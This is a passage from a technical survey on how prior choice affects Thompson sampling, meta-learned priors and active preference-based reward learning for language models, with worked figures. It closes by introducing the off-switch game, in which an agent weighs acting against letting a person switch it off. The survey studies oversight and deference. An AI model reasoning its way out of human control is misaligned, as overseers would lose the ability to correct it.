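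2. It runs Thompson sampling with that prior for the whole task.

3. It updates the distribution over priors by Bayes' rule. Priors that made the task's rewards more probable gain weight.

For unrelated actions with Gaussian priors, Kveton and colleagues assume that the agent knows the prior variance τ² and has to learn only the prior mean μ. If the agent takes an action n times in a task, the average reward is a single observation of μ with variance

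τ² + σ²/n.

More trials in one task shrink only the second part, because each task provides at most one draw from the common distribution. With τ = 0.2 and σ² = 1, 25 trials in one task estimate μ with a variance of 0.08. Spreading those trials over 25 tasks roughly halves the variance. The agent learns nothing about an action from a task in which it never takes that action, so a bad prior can persist from one task to the next.

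The agent also has to decide how to use its uncertainty about μ. Basu, Kveton and colleagues (2021), in *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits*, point out that drawing a single prior for each task makes the results highly variable. Their method, AdaTS, instead adds the uncertainty about μ to the task's own variance, so the prior is wide in early tasks and narrows as evidence accumulates. *Modified Meta-Thompson Sampling for Linear Bandits and Its Bayes Regret Analysis* (2024) describes a variant that uses the current best estimate of μ without adding this uncertainty.

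These choices matter most in the first task. Suppose A always gives a reward of 0.5, while B's mean reward varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, which the agent is given. The agent's belief about μ, B's average across tasks, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each task lasts 100 rounds, and the variant's optional scale factor is 1.

| Method | Prior on B in the first task | Chance of never trying B in that task |
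|---|---|---|
| MetaTS | Mean drawn at random, standard deviation 0.2 | About 50% |
| Best estimate only | Mean 0, standard deviation 0.2 | 54% |
| AdaTS | Mean 0, standard deviation 1.02 | Practically zero |

MetaTS draws a new prior for each task, so an unlucky draw does limited harm. The variant keeps the same prior until it happens to try B. After ten tasks with 25 trials of B each and an overall average of 1, the AdaTS prior has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.22, which is close to the true spread.

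Basu and colleagues prove that not knowing the prior mean adds regret of order √(mT) over m tasks of T rounds, up to logarithms. Even with a known prior, the usual bound on regret within tasks is of order m√(KT) for K actions. With 100 tasks of 100 rounds and ten actions, the added regret is 100 and the bound within tasks is about 3,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound for MetaTS grows faster with task length, partly because its proof uses only one trial of each action per task.

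Both groups' theorems assume that the true prior is drawn from a meta-prior the agent knows. Basu and colleagues report that AdaTS still performed well in simulations where the agent's meta-prior was wrong. A meta-learner also relies on the next task resembling earlier ones. After a hundred similar users, its prior is nearly as narrow as the spread between them, so it starts out confident and wrong about a user from a different group.

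### Why a covariance takes many more tasks

Simchowitz and colleagues use a simpler procedure that can also learn how actions are correlated. The agent explores at random for some number of tasks, estimates the prior's mean and covariance from the results, and uses that estimate as a fixed prior from then on. Their theorem on total variation distance bounds the reward lost to the remaining error in each later task.

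With K actions, on the order of K⁴/ε² exploration tasks are provably enough to bring the learned Gaussian prior within total variation distance ε of the correct one. If the agent already knows the covariance, on the order of K²/ε² tasks are enough. With six actions, K⁴ is 1,296 and K² is 36. With twenty, they are 160,000 and 400.

The difference comes from how often a task provides relevant data. Suppose the agent picks two actions at random in each exploration task. Its first pick gives information about a particular action's mean reward in one task out of K. To learn how two particular actions vary together, the agent needs a reward from both in the same task, which happens in two tasks out of K². The squared error after N tasks is therefore of order K/N for each mean and K²/N for each covariance. There are K means and about K² entries in the covariance matrix, so the total squared error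 is of order K²/N for the means and K⁴/N for the covariance matrix.

#### The six-action experiment

The experiment mentioned earlier, with six actions in two correlated groups and ten rounds per task, illustrates these numbers in practice. The true prior means were 0.5, 0 and 0 in one group and 0.1, 0 and 0 in the other. The prior variances and the noise variance were all 1, and the correlation within each group was 0.9. Simchowitz and colleagues ran four versions of Thompson sampling for 10,000 tasks and repeated the experiment 100 times.

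| Prior | Reward per task, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Correct prior | Highest |
| Learned mean and learned covariance | Close to the correct prior |
| Learned mean, no correlations assumed | Much lower |
| Mean 0, variance 1, no correlations, never updated | Lowest |

Both learned priors used 5,000 exploration tasks in the final comparison, half of the total. The comparison covers only the other 5,000, so it leaves out the reward lost during exploration. The agent that learned the covariance acted at random throughout its exploration tasks and earned 1 per task on average. Always taking the first action would have earned 5, so the agent gave up at least 20,000 units of reward, which a service with a few hundred users could never recover. The agent that learned only the mean lost less reward while exploring, since it took one random action per task and used Thompson sampling for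 the other nine rounds.

The learning curves that Simchowitz and colleagues plot are also somewhat optimistic. Each point shows the result for the best of 25 exploration lengths, chosen afterwards, while a designer has to choose one length in advance.

More structure makes a prior quicker to learn. In a second experiment, rewards depended on six features that actions shared, and 1,000 exploration tasks were enough to match the correct prior. A third experiment had twenty actions but only sixteen possible reward functions, so the agent only had to count how often each function occurred. After 100 exploration tasks, Thompson sampling was close to its performance with the correct prior.

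### Choosing among candidate priors during one task

An agent that faces a single task has no earlier tasks to learn from, but its designer can give it several candidate priors. Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling*, study how to choose among such candidates when the priors are Gaussian processes, which extend Gaussian priors to whole functions. The mean rewards of any finite set of actions have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a formula called the kernel gives the covariance between any two of them. The kernel determines, for example, how smooth the agent expects the reward function to be.

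They compare two ways to use the candidates. In the elimination method, the agent draws one reward function from each remaining prior's posterior and takes the action with the highest value in any of the draws. It then subtracts the reward predicted by the prior behind that highest value from the reward it received, and adds the difference to a running total for that prior. When the total moves too far from zero in either direction, the agent discards the prior.

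This test can miss a prior whose predictions are right on average but far too confident, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The agent also tests a prior only when that prior's draw is selected, so it may never test a very pessimistic one. Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani warn that the remaining priors are not necessarily reasonable. In their experiments, the method discarded at most about one candidate on average.

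The other method is Thompson sampling on two levels. The agent gives each candidate prior a probability, draws a prior, and then draws a reward function from the posterior under that prior. After each reward, it updates the probability of every candidate according to how well that candidate predicted the reward. Unlike MetaTS, this method draws a new prior in every round.

#### What the search costs

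The main part of the regret bound for elimination grows with the square root of the number of candidates, so it is twice as large with four candidates as with one. The bound also contains a term that Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani could not show to grow more slowly than T. For two-level sampling, they prove a bound in which every term grows more slowly than T, although one term is proportional to the number of candidates times √T. They also identify errors in two earlier proofs for this kind of sampling.

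Two-level sampling performed better in simulations than the bound suggests. One simulation had six candidate priors with different kernels, 500 actions, and 500 runs of 500 rounds each. Two-level sampling used the correct prior in 63% of rounds, and its regret was close to that of an agent given the correct prior at the start. Elimination used the correct prior in about 17% of rounds, no better than picking one of the six at random. In another experiment, as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 16, the regret of elimination grew roughly with the square root of that number, while the regret of two-level sampling stayed about the same.

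Always using the most probable prior led to significantly higher regret than two-level sampling because it explored too little in some runs. It picked the correct prior about as often, in 62.9% of rounds.

The list of candidate priors included the correct one in all of these simulations. Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani also used measurements from indoor sensors, road traffic and rainfall, where no candidate was guaranteed to be correct. They built the candidates from earlier data and tested on later data. Two-level sampling still had the lowest regret, or was within one standard error of the lowest, on all three datasets.

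#### Choosing among whole learners

*Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) shows how much performance depends on having a good learner among the candidates. Its selector chooses among several learning algorithms, each with its own prior. In every round, it draws mean rewards from its own posterior and calculates how much each learner would have lost so far if those were the true means. The learner with the smallest loss chooses the next action.

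They tested it on two actions with prior means of 0 and 0.1, prior standard deviations of 0.05 and a noise variance of 1. Each prior therefore carried as much weight as 400 observations. When they gave the selector a prior with means of 0 and −0.1, which favours the wrong action, it recovered over 5,000 rounds as long as one of the learners had the correct prior. When no learner did, it performed poorly. Their regret bound assumes that the selector's prior is correct, so it does not explain the recovery.

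Letting the learners share all their data improved the selector's results in every version of this test, but it also makes priors harder to compare in experiments. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) suggests that when two Thompson samplers share data, the one with the worse prior corrects it faster, so the gap between them shrinks. A designer who tests two priors side by side on shared data may conclude that they are equally good.

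### Priors from logged choices

Before an agent begins to collect rewards, companies often have records of which of two options people preferred. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) introduced warmPref-PS, an algorithm that turns these records into a prior, and Agnihotri (2025) uses it in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*. The agent applies Bayes' rule to the recorded choices, uses the resulting posterior as its prior, and then runs Thompson sampling on numerical rewards.

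The rater, the person who made the choices, may choose inconsistently or be mistaken about the rewards, and the algorithm allows for both. To model inconsistency, it multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model by a consistency parameter. To model mistaken beliefs, Agnihotri assumes that the rater's parameters equal θ* plus Gaussian error with standard deviation s. Even an endless log of choices then leaves the agent uncertain about θ*, because the choices reflect only what the rater believes. The remaining variance of each parameter is close to s² if the agent's starting prior was wide, and smaller if the prior was narrower.

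Both settings control how much weight the prior gets. A choice between evenly matched options carries as much information as 25 rewards with noise variance 1 if the consistency is 10, Agnihotri's usual value, but only as much as a quarter of one such reward if the consistency is 1. A designer who assumes 10 when the true value is 1 therefore gives such choices a hundred times too much weight.

Agnihotri tested a version that approximates the posterior by perturbing a loss function, as described earlier. The simulations had 50 actions, six features and 300 rounds, with five runs per setting. Even five logged choices from a rater with a consistency of 5 reduced regret by 25 to 50%. Agnihotri then made the agent's assumptions about the rater wrong in three ways:

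- The rater always chose the option they believed was better, though the agent expected some randomness.
- The agent used wrong values for the rater's consistency or the size of the rater's error.
- The agent had to estimate the consistency from the log.

Wrong or estimated settings made the algorithm worse, but in all three tests it still did better than Thompson sampling without the log.

In all of these tests, the simulated rater's error was random and centred on the truth, so it was as likely to favour the best action as to count against it. Real raters may share a bias, for instance against an unfamiliar option. Suppose A is known to pay 0.5 and B pays 0.8, but all the raters believe B is worth 0.2. If the designer sets s to 0.05 and the agent starts from a wide prior, a long enough log gives it a prior on B with a mean of about 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. Thompson sampling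 then needs about a billion rounds to try B, as in the first example with these two options, and logging more choices from the same raters would not help.

A language model could also supply a prior by guessing how many readers will click on a new headline. The agent of Cai and colleagues already does something similar when its sequence model predicts outcomes from headlines. The weight given to a guess should depend on how far off earlier guesses were. If they were too low by 0.1 on average, the designer can add 0.1 to new ones. If the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the noise variance is 1, the prior should count as about 11 observations. This check needs outcomes for headlines that the model rated poorly as well as for those it rated highly, but an agent that acted on the guesses would have collected few outcomes for the poorly rated ones.

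### What each safeguard costs when the prior was right

A designer who cannot improve the prior can make the agent less dependent on it. The table compares five ways to do this in the earlier example, where A gives a reward of 0.5, the prior on B has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and the noise variance is 1. The figures are approximate losses for Thompson sampling over 1,000 rounds, calculated as if every reward from B equaled its mean. The prior is right when B's mean reward is 0 and badly wrong when it is 1.

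| Safeguard | Loss when B pays 0 | Loss when B pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 290 |
| Wider covariance: standard deviation raised to 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Heavier tails: Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scale 0.2 | 6 | 36 |
| Diffuse mixture: 5% weight on a prior with standard deviation 1 | 4 | 78 |
| Forced exploration: at least a 10% chance of B in every round | 50 | 76 |
| Down-weighted likelihood: each reward counts as half | 3 | More than 400 |

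If these were the only two possibilities, widening the prior would be worthwhile once the chance that B yields 1 exceeded about 3%. The threshold is about 1% for the mixture and about 18% for forced exploration.

**Wider covariance** repairs a prior mean that is too low and a variance that is too small. The amount of testing it requires grows with the number of poor actions, because the agent has to try each one. Adding to the diagonal of Σ0 weakens every correlation, including false ones, while multiplying all of Σ0 by a constant leaves them unchanged. If two actions have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, adding 1 to each variance halves the correlation to 0.45. Multiplying also does nothing for a point-mass prior, whose variance stays at zero.

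**Heavier tails** make the agent give up its prior when the data contradict it. Student's t distribution puts more probability far from its centre than a Gaussian does, so surprising rewards shift the agent's estimate more. After 25 rewards that average 1, its estimate of B is 0.83, compared with 0.50 under the Gaussian prior. But this helps only once the agent has data on B. The chance of trying B in the first round rises only from 0.6% to 4.4%, so the agent still takes about 23 rounds on average to try it.

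**A diffuse mixture** works in a similar way, and its worst-case harm is easier to bound. As with the contaminated priors described earlier, 5% diffuse weight moves the prior by a total variation distance of at most 0.05. If the original prior is correct, the KL divergence is at most 0.051. The mixture can also repair a prior that rules out the truth, as long as the diffuse part does not. If the diffuse part has no correlations, the data can move weight away from false correlations in the original prior. The protection starts slowly, because the agent draws from the diffuse part only one time in twenty until rewards from B begin to favour it.

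**Forced exploration** supplies missing data, whatever kind of prior error caused the gap. It doesn't change how the agent interprets the data, so it can't correct a point-mass prior, and a narrow prior still takes many trials to overcome. The loss from exploring also grows with time. If the agent has a fixed 10% chance of choosing B and B's reward is 0, it loses 50 over 1,000 rounds and 500 over 10,000. Shrinking that probability over time reduces the loss but corrects a bad prior more slowly. Where one wrong action does permanent damage, forced exploration may be worse than no safeguard.

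**Down-weighting the likelihood** doesn't fix any of the prior errors discussed here. It makes the agent learn more slowly, so overcoming the bad prior takes 50 rewards of 1 instead of 25. It is meant for errors in the noise model. For example, if each reward appears twice in the agent's records, counting each one as half restores the correct posterior. Down-weighting the prior instead makes the agent learn faster, and for a Gaussian prior it is the same as widening the covariance.

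## Priors when the reward is learned from human choices

The losses in that comparison apply when the agent sees a numerical reward after each action. An agent that learns from a person's choices between two options gets less information from each observation. Some properties of the reward function also don't affect the choices, so the agent's beliefs about them can come only from its prior.

### What choices cannot reveal

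Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model, so no number of answers can determine the overall reward level.

The level matters when the agent compares options it asked about with one it did not. Suppose the agent knows that A is worth 0.5 but does not know that B is worth 0.8 and C is worth 0.2. The person compares only B with C, so many times that the agent learns the difference of 0.6 exactly. If the prior gave B and C independent Gaussian distributions with the same mean m and variance, the agent's estimates are m + 0.3 for B and m − 0.3 for C. With m = 0, it values B at 0.3 and takes A. With m = 0.5, it gets both values right. With m = 1, it ranks even C above A. Further comparisons of B with C would not change these estimates, but comparisons of B with A would correct the error.

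Raters compare two responses to the same prompt (the text a user enters), so a language model's reward function has a separate unknown additive constant for every prompt. This is usually harmless because training adjusts the probabilities of responses within each prompt, where the constant cancels out.

Choices also cannot separate the size of the rewards from how consistently the person chooses. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) multiplies every reward in the Bradley–Terry model by a constant β, which is large for a person who answers consistently. Only the product of β and θ affects the choices. If a person picks B over A 57% of the time, the reward difference could be 0.3 with β = 1 or 0.03 with β = 10. The designer has to assume a value for β or a typical size for θ.

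A wrong assumption about β doesn't change the ranking of the options, but it can turn a good prior into a bad one. Suppose the true reward difference between two options is 0.3, and the agent's prior on it has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The true difference is then only 1.5 standard deviations from the prior mean. If the person's β is 10 but the agent assumes it is 1, the agent would have to infer a difference of 3 to explain the person's answers, which is 15 standard deviations from the prior mean.

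### How many answers it takes to outweigh a prior

When β = 1 and two options differ by one unit in a single feature, the Laplace formula given earlier implies that each choice adds p(1 − p) to the precision, which is at most 1/4. A prior with standard deviation 0.2 has a precision of 25, so the person has to answer at least 100 questions before the data weigh as much as the prior. If the person picks the same option 95% of the time, they have to answer more than 500.

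In the earlier example, where B is worth 1 and the prior on B has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, the agent needed 25 rewards of exactly 1 to raise its estimate of B to A's 0.5. A person choosing between A and B picks B 62% of the time. If the observed choices match that frequency exactly, the agent's most probable value for B reaches 0.5 after about 102 choices.

The count depends on β because the precision an answer adds grows with β². Zhou and Biyik simulate raters with β = 7, whose choices between evenly matched options add 49 times as much precision as they would with β = 1.

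### The prior chooses the first questions

An agent that picks questions by expected information or by disagreement has only its prior to use in choosing the first question. *APReL* describes one way to improve that prior with demonstrations, such as a person steering the robot. The method multiplies an initial distribution over the reward weights by the probability of the demonstrations and uses the result as the prior for the first question.

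Disagreement here means the variance, across plausible values of θ, of the predicted probability that the person picks the first option. The table gives this variance and the expected information for three questions about a pair of articles.

| The articles differ in | Prior on the reward difference | Variance of the predicted choice | Expected information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.043 | 0.13 |
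| Accuracy | Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Tone | Mean 0, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

Both rules ask about length first. If the person doesn't care about length, the agent still needs about 96 answers about it before its uncertainty about length falls to the level it assumed for tone. With a budget of 60 questions, it would therefore never ask about tone. If the prior on tone was too narrow and the person cares a lot about tone, the agent never finds out, whereas questions picked at random would have covered it.

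A tiny error in the prior can change which question some rules ask. *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification* (2016) gives an example with two yes-or-no questions and four hypotheses, one for each possible pair of answers. The rule compares questions by how many hypotheses of non-negligible probability an answer would eliminate. Under the correct prior, two hypotheses share nearly all the probability and disagree only about question 1, so the rule asks question 1. If the prior moves a tiny amount of probability to the other two hypotheses, all four count, the questions tie, and the rule may ask question 2, even though its answer is almost certain under the correct prior.

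Ranking questions by variance would avoid this mistake. If each of the two unlikely hypotheses has a probability of 0.001, the variance is 0.25 for question 1 and 0.002 for question 2. Small errors in the prior change the variance only slightly, but they can still reverse the order of two questions with similar scores.

### Asking to learn, or showing what may be best

An agent may not need the full reward function to find the best behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) argues that an agent should ask questions to identify the reward function only as far as it affects the behaviour the designer cares about.

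Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested this distinction on a language model. Their "infomax" rule shows the rater the two responses on which the reward functions in the agent's belief disagree most. Double Thompson sampling draws two reward functions from that belief and shows the best response under each, so it favours responses that have some chance of being the best.

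Suppose the agent's beliefs about two good responses each have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, while its belief about a poor one has mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Infomax compares a good response with the poor one, because the predicted choice varies about three times as much for that pair as for the two good ones. The poor response has only a 2% chance of being the best, so double Thompson sampling includes it in about one question in twenty.

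The two rules therefore depend on the prior in different ways. Suppose the third response is the best but its prior mean is far too low. Infomax then queries it immediately, while double Thompson sampling takes longer. If the prior standard deviation is also far too small, both rules take a long time to query it.

In the experiment, Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and the agent chose two to compare. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the raters. Dwaracherla and colleagues represented the agent's uncertainty with ten small networks, each anchored to its own random starting weights, much like the ensembles of Pearce and colleagues. They measured the agent's win rate, the average probability that the simulated rater prefers the agent's best response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

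Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling needed only about 3,000 questions to match the win rate that ordinary random pairs reached after 30,000. It also beat the best rule tested that used a single reward estimate without uncertainty.

On one prompt, uncertainty helped an agent recover from a mistaken belief. The simulated rater preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time, but at some points in training, both the agent using double Thompson sampling and the agent with a single estimate predicted that the second was better. The interval around the ensemble's prediction still included the correct ranking, and the agent using double Thompson sampling eventually corrected itself, while the other agent did not.

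These raters also illustrate the ambiguity between reward size and consistency. The simulator gave the same answer to a repeated question 62% of the time on average, about the rate that a 75–25 split would produce. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute most of this variation to differences between people. A 75% preference could mean that everyone slightly prefers a response, or that three quarters of people strongly prefer it and the rest strongly object. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same reward difference in both cases.

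The researchers tuned the prior's strength, among other settings, using a scale parameter that controlled how much the ten networks' outputs differed. They tried values of 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept the best for each agent, but do not report how the other values performed.

### A tenfold saving on a larger model

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues report a much larger experiment. They trained Gemma, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. They simulated the raters with the Bradley–Terry model and a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. The win rate is the trained model's against its original version on 1,000 new prompts.

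The agent estimated its uncertainty using 100 pairs of small networks. Each pair combined a prior function, described earlier, with a network that learned from the choices. Every network took as input the language model's embedding of a response, a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and response together. The networks increased the model's size by well under 5%.

For each prompt, the algorithm went through these steps.

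1. The current language model wrote sixteen responses, which gives 120 possible pairs.

2. Each of the 100 network pairs predicted the probability that the rater would prefer one response to the other.

3. The algorithm showed the simulated rater the two responses for which these predictions had the largest variance.

4. After every 64 choices, it updated the reward model, the 100 trainable networks and the language model.

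This method reached the same win rate with fewer than 20,000 choices as offline training did with 200,000. Offline training collects all the choices using responses from the original model, then fits a reward model, and then trains the language model.

#### What the random networks contributed

Asghari and colleagues give examples of the queries the ensemble would select before any training, when its disagreement comes entirely from random weights. For a prompt to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative, the pair of responses with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", and the pair with the smallest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

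The random networks contained no information about what people prefer, so the embedding probably explains why these questions look sensible. Two responses with the same meaning have similar embeddings, and a random network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The embedding therefore helps determine which rewards are correlated under the prior, as a prior covariance does. It could also cause the same kind of error as a false correlation. If two responses have nearly identical embeddings but one contains a subtle mistake that people care about, the pair is unlikely to be selected for a question.

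Asghari and colleagues do not report results for different scales of the prior functions. In earlier experiments by Osband and colleagues, the scale strongly affected how quickly an agent found rewards, so it is unclear whether the tenfold saving would hold with a poorly chosen scale.

#### Online training and exploration

Several changes contribute to the tenfold figure, because the offline method differs from the full method in more than its choice of questions. Asghari and colleagues also tested an online method without exploration. Like the full method, it updates after every 64 choices and learns from the current model's responses, but it picks two of the sixteen responses at random.

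| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| Offline to online | Responses come from the current model, updates are continuous, and training adds a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal |
| Online to full method | Disagreement selects the pair, and the reward model has a larger output network |

The positive constant prevents a collapse in performance that Asghari and colleagues saw in earlier online methods. The larger output network did not help the other methods, so comparing the online method with the full method is a fairly clean test of choosing questions by disagreement. The full method had the higher win rate, but Asghari and colleagues show the gap only as two curves and do not say how many choices exploration alone saved. The tenfold saving should therefore not be credited to the prior functions alone.

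#### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would give their method the same win rate as offline training with a billion. They fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

separately to each method, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. The projection takes the offline curve 5,000 times beyond the 200,000 choices available. It also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison.

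The result is very sensitive to b. A tenfold saving at 20,000 choices becomes a thousandfold saving at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the full method as for offline training. If b were only 1.8 times as large, the saving would be about 230-fold. The thousandfold figure is therefore a rough projection, with much weaker support than the tenfold one.

#### A negative result

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection when training language models of up to 7 billion parameters with online direct preference optimisation. It attributes this to the variety of responses the current model already produces and to the "strong priors" of pretrained models. "Priors" here means the general knowledge and tendencies a model has from pretraining, not a distribution over θ.

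The experiments tested only one active strategy, which picks prompts by entropy and then filters pairs by the gap between their estimated rewards. This is quite different from choosing pairs on which 100 reward models disagree, so the two results do not contradict each other. But the experiments show that a language model can learn well from random pairs, which makes it more important to know how large the separate gain from exploration is.

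### A posterior with an unstated prior

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, measure uncertainty by applying the Laplace approximation to only the last layer of the reward model, which has about 512 parameters. The agent picks one response by sampling from this approximate posterior, then picks a rival for it. The choice of rival depends on a setting α, which favours strong responses at α = 1 and responses for which the outcome is most uncertain at α = 0.

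The paper does not state a prior mean or variance, although the method needs a prior early on. Each comparison adds precision in only one direction, and the model updates every 200 comparisons, so after the first batch at least 312 of the 512 directions have no data. Without a prior, the variance in those directions would be infinite. The software must have used some penalty or default, which would have strongly influenced the first questions.

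The experiment tested the method on Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters, and used another reward model in place of human raters. The baseline was ordinary training on random pairs. Accuracy is the share of new comparisons that the learned reward model predicted correctly, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Training comparisons | Runs | Random pairs | Best α | Range over five values of α |
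|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3 | 0.561 | 0.597 (α = 0.5) | 0.577 to 0.597 |
| 3,500 | 1 | 0.549 | 0.635 (α = 1) | 0.587 to 0.635 |

Cercola and colleagues report the second gain as 14%, but these figures give nearly 16%. Every value of α beat random pairs in both tests, which is encouraging. However, the larger test used a single run, and the baseline did slightly worse there despite having more data, so chance probably affected the size of the gain. Cercola and colleagues also picked the best α after seeing the results.

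In a separate test, they looked for the lowest point of a standard mathematical function using comparisons alone. With two variables, their method ended with 44% less error than a baseline Gaussian process, on average over five runs. But the Gaussian process completed only about 850 comparisons within the ten-hour limit, so this result reflects computing speed as well as the quality of the two priors.

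Cercola and colleagues describe their uncertainty estimates as calibrated, meaning that events predicted with 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. They do not report measuring calibration.

### A prior confined to 200 directions

Zhou and Biyik state their prior in full. Their method, PreferenceEKF, updates a Gaussian belief after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, which approximates a curved relationship with a straight line near the current estimate. A full covariance matrix for a neural network would be too large, so the filter works in only 200 directions. The prior in each direction has mean 0 and variance 0.07.

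These directions come from the path a network's weights took while it was trained on eight labelled comparisons. The prior mean for the whole network is therefore the result of a small amount of data. The network has more than 4,000 weights, and the prior is a point mass, with zero variance, in every direction outside the chosen 200. The method can therefore work only if changing the weights along those 200 directions can produce a good enough reward function.

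Zhou and Biyik tested this part of the prior on one task with three random seeds. Directions from the training path worked well when there were few of them, but randomly chosen directions matched or outperformed them when there were more.

They describe the effect of the prior's width only in words. With a wide prior and a low assumed noise level, predictions improved for a few questions and then steadily got worse. With a narrow prior and a high assumed noise level, predictions hardly improved. The noise variance they chose, 0.07, is too low for close choices, because the outcome of a choice between evenly matched options has a variance of 0.25. The filter therefore gains at least 3.6 times as much precision from such a choice as it would under the Bradley–Terry model. As a result, the prior loses influence sooner, but the filter may become overconfident.

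#### Better beliefs, similar questions

The main experiment covered twelve simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. Each agent could ask 60 questions after the initial eight comparisons, and simulated raters answered between 5% and 15% of them wrongly. The score measures how well the reward model predicted new choices throughout learning. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least as large if choosing questions had no benefit.

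| Method | Gain from choosing questions over random ones | p-value | PreferenceEKF's lead when both choose questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | – |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Dropout (randomly disabling parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Slow, accurate sampling of the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

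PreferenceEKF clearly beat three of the four alternatives and did about as well as the fourth, slow sampling, in 12 minutes instead of 13 hours. Choosing questions by expected information added little, so PreferenceEKF's advantage came mainly from how it represented and updated its belief. When Zhou and Biyik chose questions by disagreement instead, PreferenceEKF did no better than with random questions, and on two tasks it did much worse.

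Differences in the priors may explain part of PreferenceEKF's lead over the Laplace baseline. The baseline had a fixed prior precision of 1,000, or a standard deviation of about 0.03 for each weight. PreferenceEKF's prior had a standard deviation of about 0.26 in each of its 200 directions, which Zhou and Biyik had tuned. A fairer comparison would tune both priors.

They measured calibration as the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. PreferenceEKF had the smallest gap of the five methods on one task with three seeds. On the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, it came second to the ensemble of five. Both measures cover only single predictions, which are an easier test of uncertainty than the joint predictions discussed earlier. In the Gemini Nano experiment, one network matched an ensemble on single predictions but did much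 worse on joint ones.

Zhou and Biyik also trained control policies on the learned rewards. The policies performed similarly across all the methods, even though the methods' predictions of human choices differed. An error that the prior introduces into the reward model does not always change which behaviour is best.

#### When the answers come from real people

The results were worse with real choices from a crowd of people. No method predicted these choices well, and none did better with selected questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the people had different preferences, which a single Gaussian belief cannot represent. If so, the model was misspecified.

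*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found a similar pattern in simulations. The further a person's true preferences were from anything the model could represent, the worse the questions it chose did compared with random ones. The model used its mistaken assumptions to decide which questions were informative. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) hypothesizes that assuming noisier choices would reduce this kind of bias. In our notation, that means a smaller β, which also makes the agent slower to abandon its prior.

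### The missing test of the prior

None of the four main experiments measured the effect of a prior that was wrong by a known amount.

| Experiment | Prior on the reward | Variations reported |
|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Ten networks with random starting weights | Three scales tried, results only for the best |
| Asghari and colleagues | 100 fixed random networks | None |
| Cercola and colleagues | Not stated | None |
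| Zhou and Biyik | Mean 0 and variance 0.07 in 200 directions | Directions tested on one task, width described in words |

These experiments show that a tuned or default prior can work well with simulated raters, but not how much worse the agents would do with a bad prior or how many answers they would need to recover from it.

The most useful missing ablation would repeat the experiment of Asghari and colleagues with the prior functions multiplied by, say, 0, 0.3, 1 and 3, keeping everything else unchanged and using random pairs as the control. A second version could start from a reward model trained on raters with a known bias, such as a preference for long responses, then switch to ordinary raters and count how many choices it takes for the bias to disappear. The type of prior network may also matter. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) compared two types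 on an artificial regression task and found that one gave better-calibrated uncertainty.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026) comes closer to what is needed, with a small-scale test that varied a Gaussian prior over feature weights in two simulated environments. The initial information about the reward left one or two features underspecified. A prior that treated those features separately beat a standard prior by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 configurations. The test also included mistakes about which features were underspecified. A misclassified feature got a prior mean of zero although its true weight was not zero, and the agent chose worse behaviour until the person's answers supplied the missing information.

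## Wrong priors about what people want, and the willingness to defer

An agent that learns from a person's answers can recover from a bad prior as long as it keeps asking. But the agent also uses its prior to calculate whether asking is worthwhile, and the same calculation determines whether it has a reason to let the person stop it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that is considering an action but does not know exactly the action's value U to a person. With a linear reward function, U is θ*·x for that action. The agent can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off. The agent tries to maximise value for the person and gets no reward for staying on.

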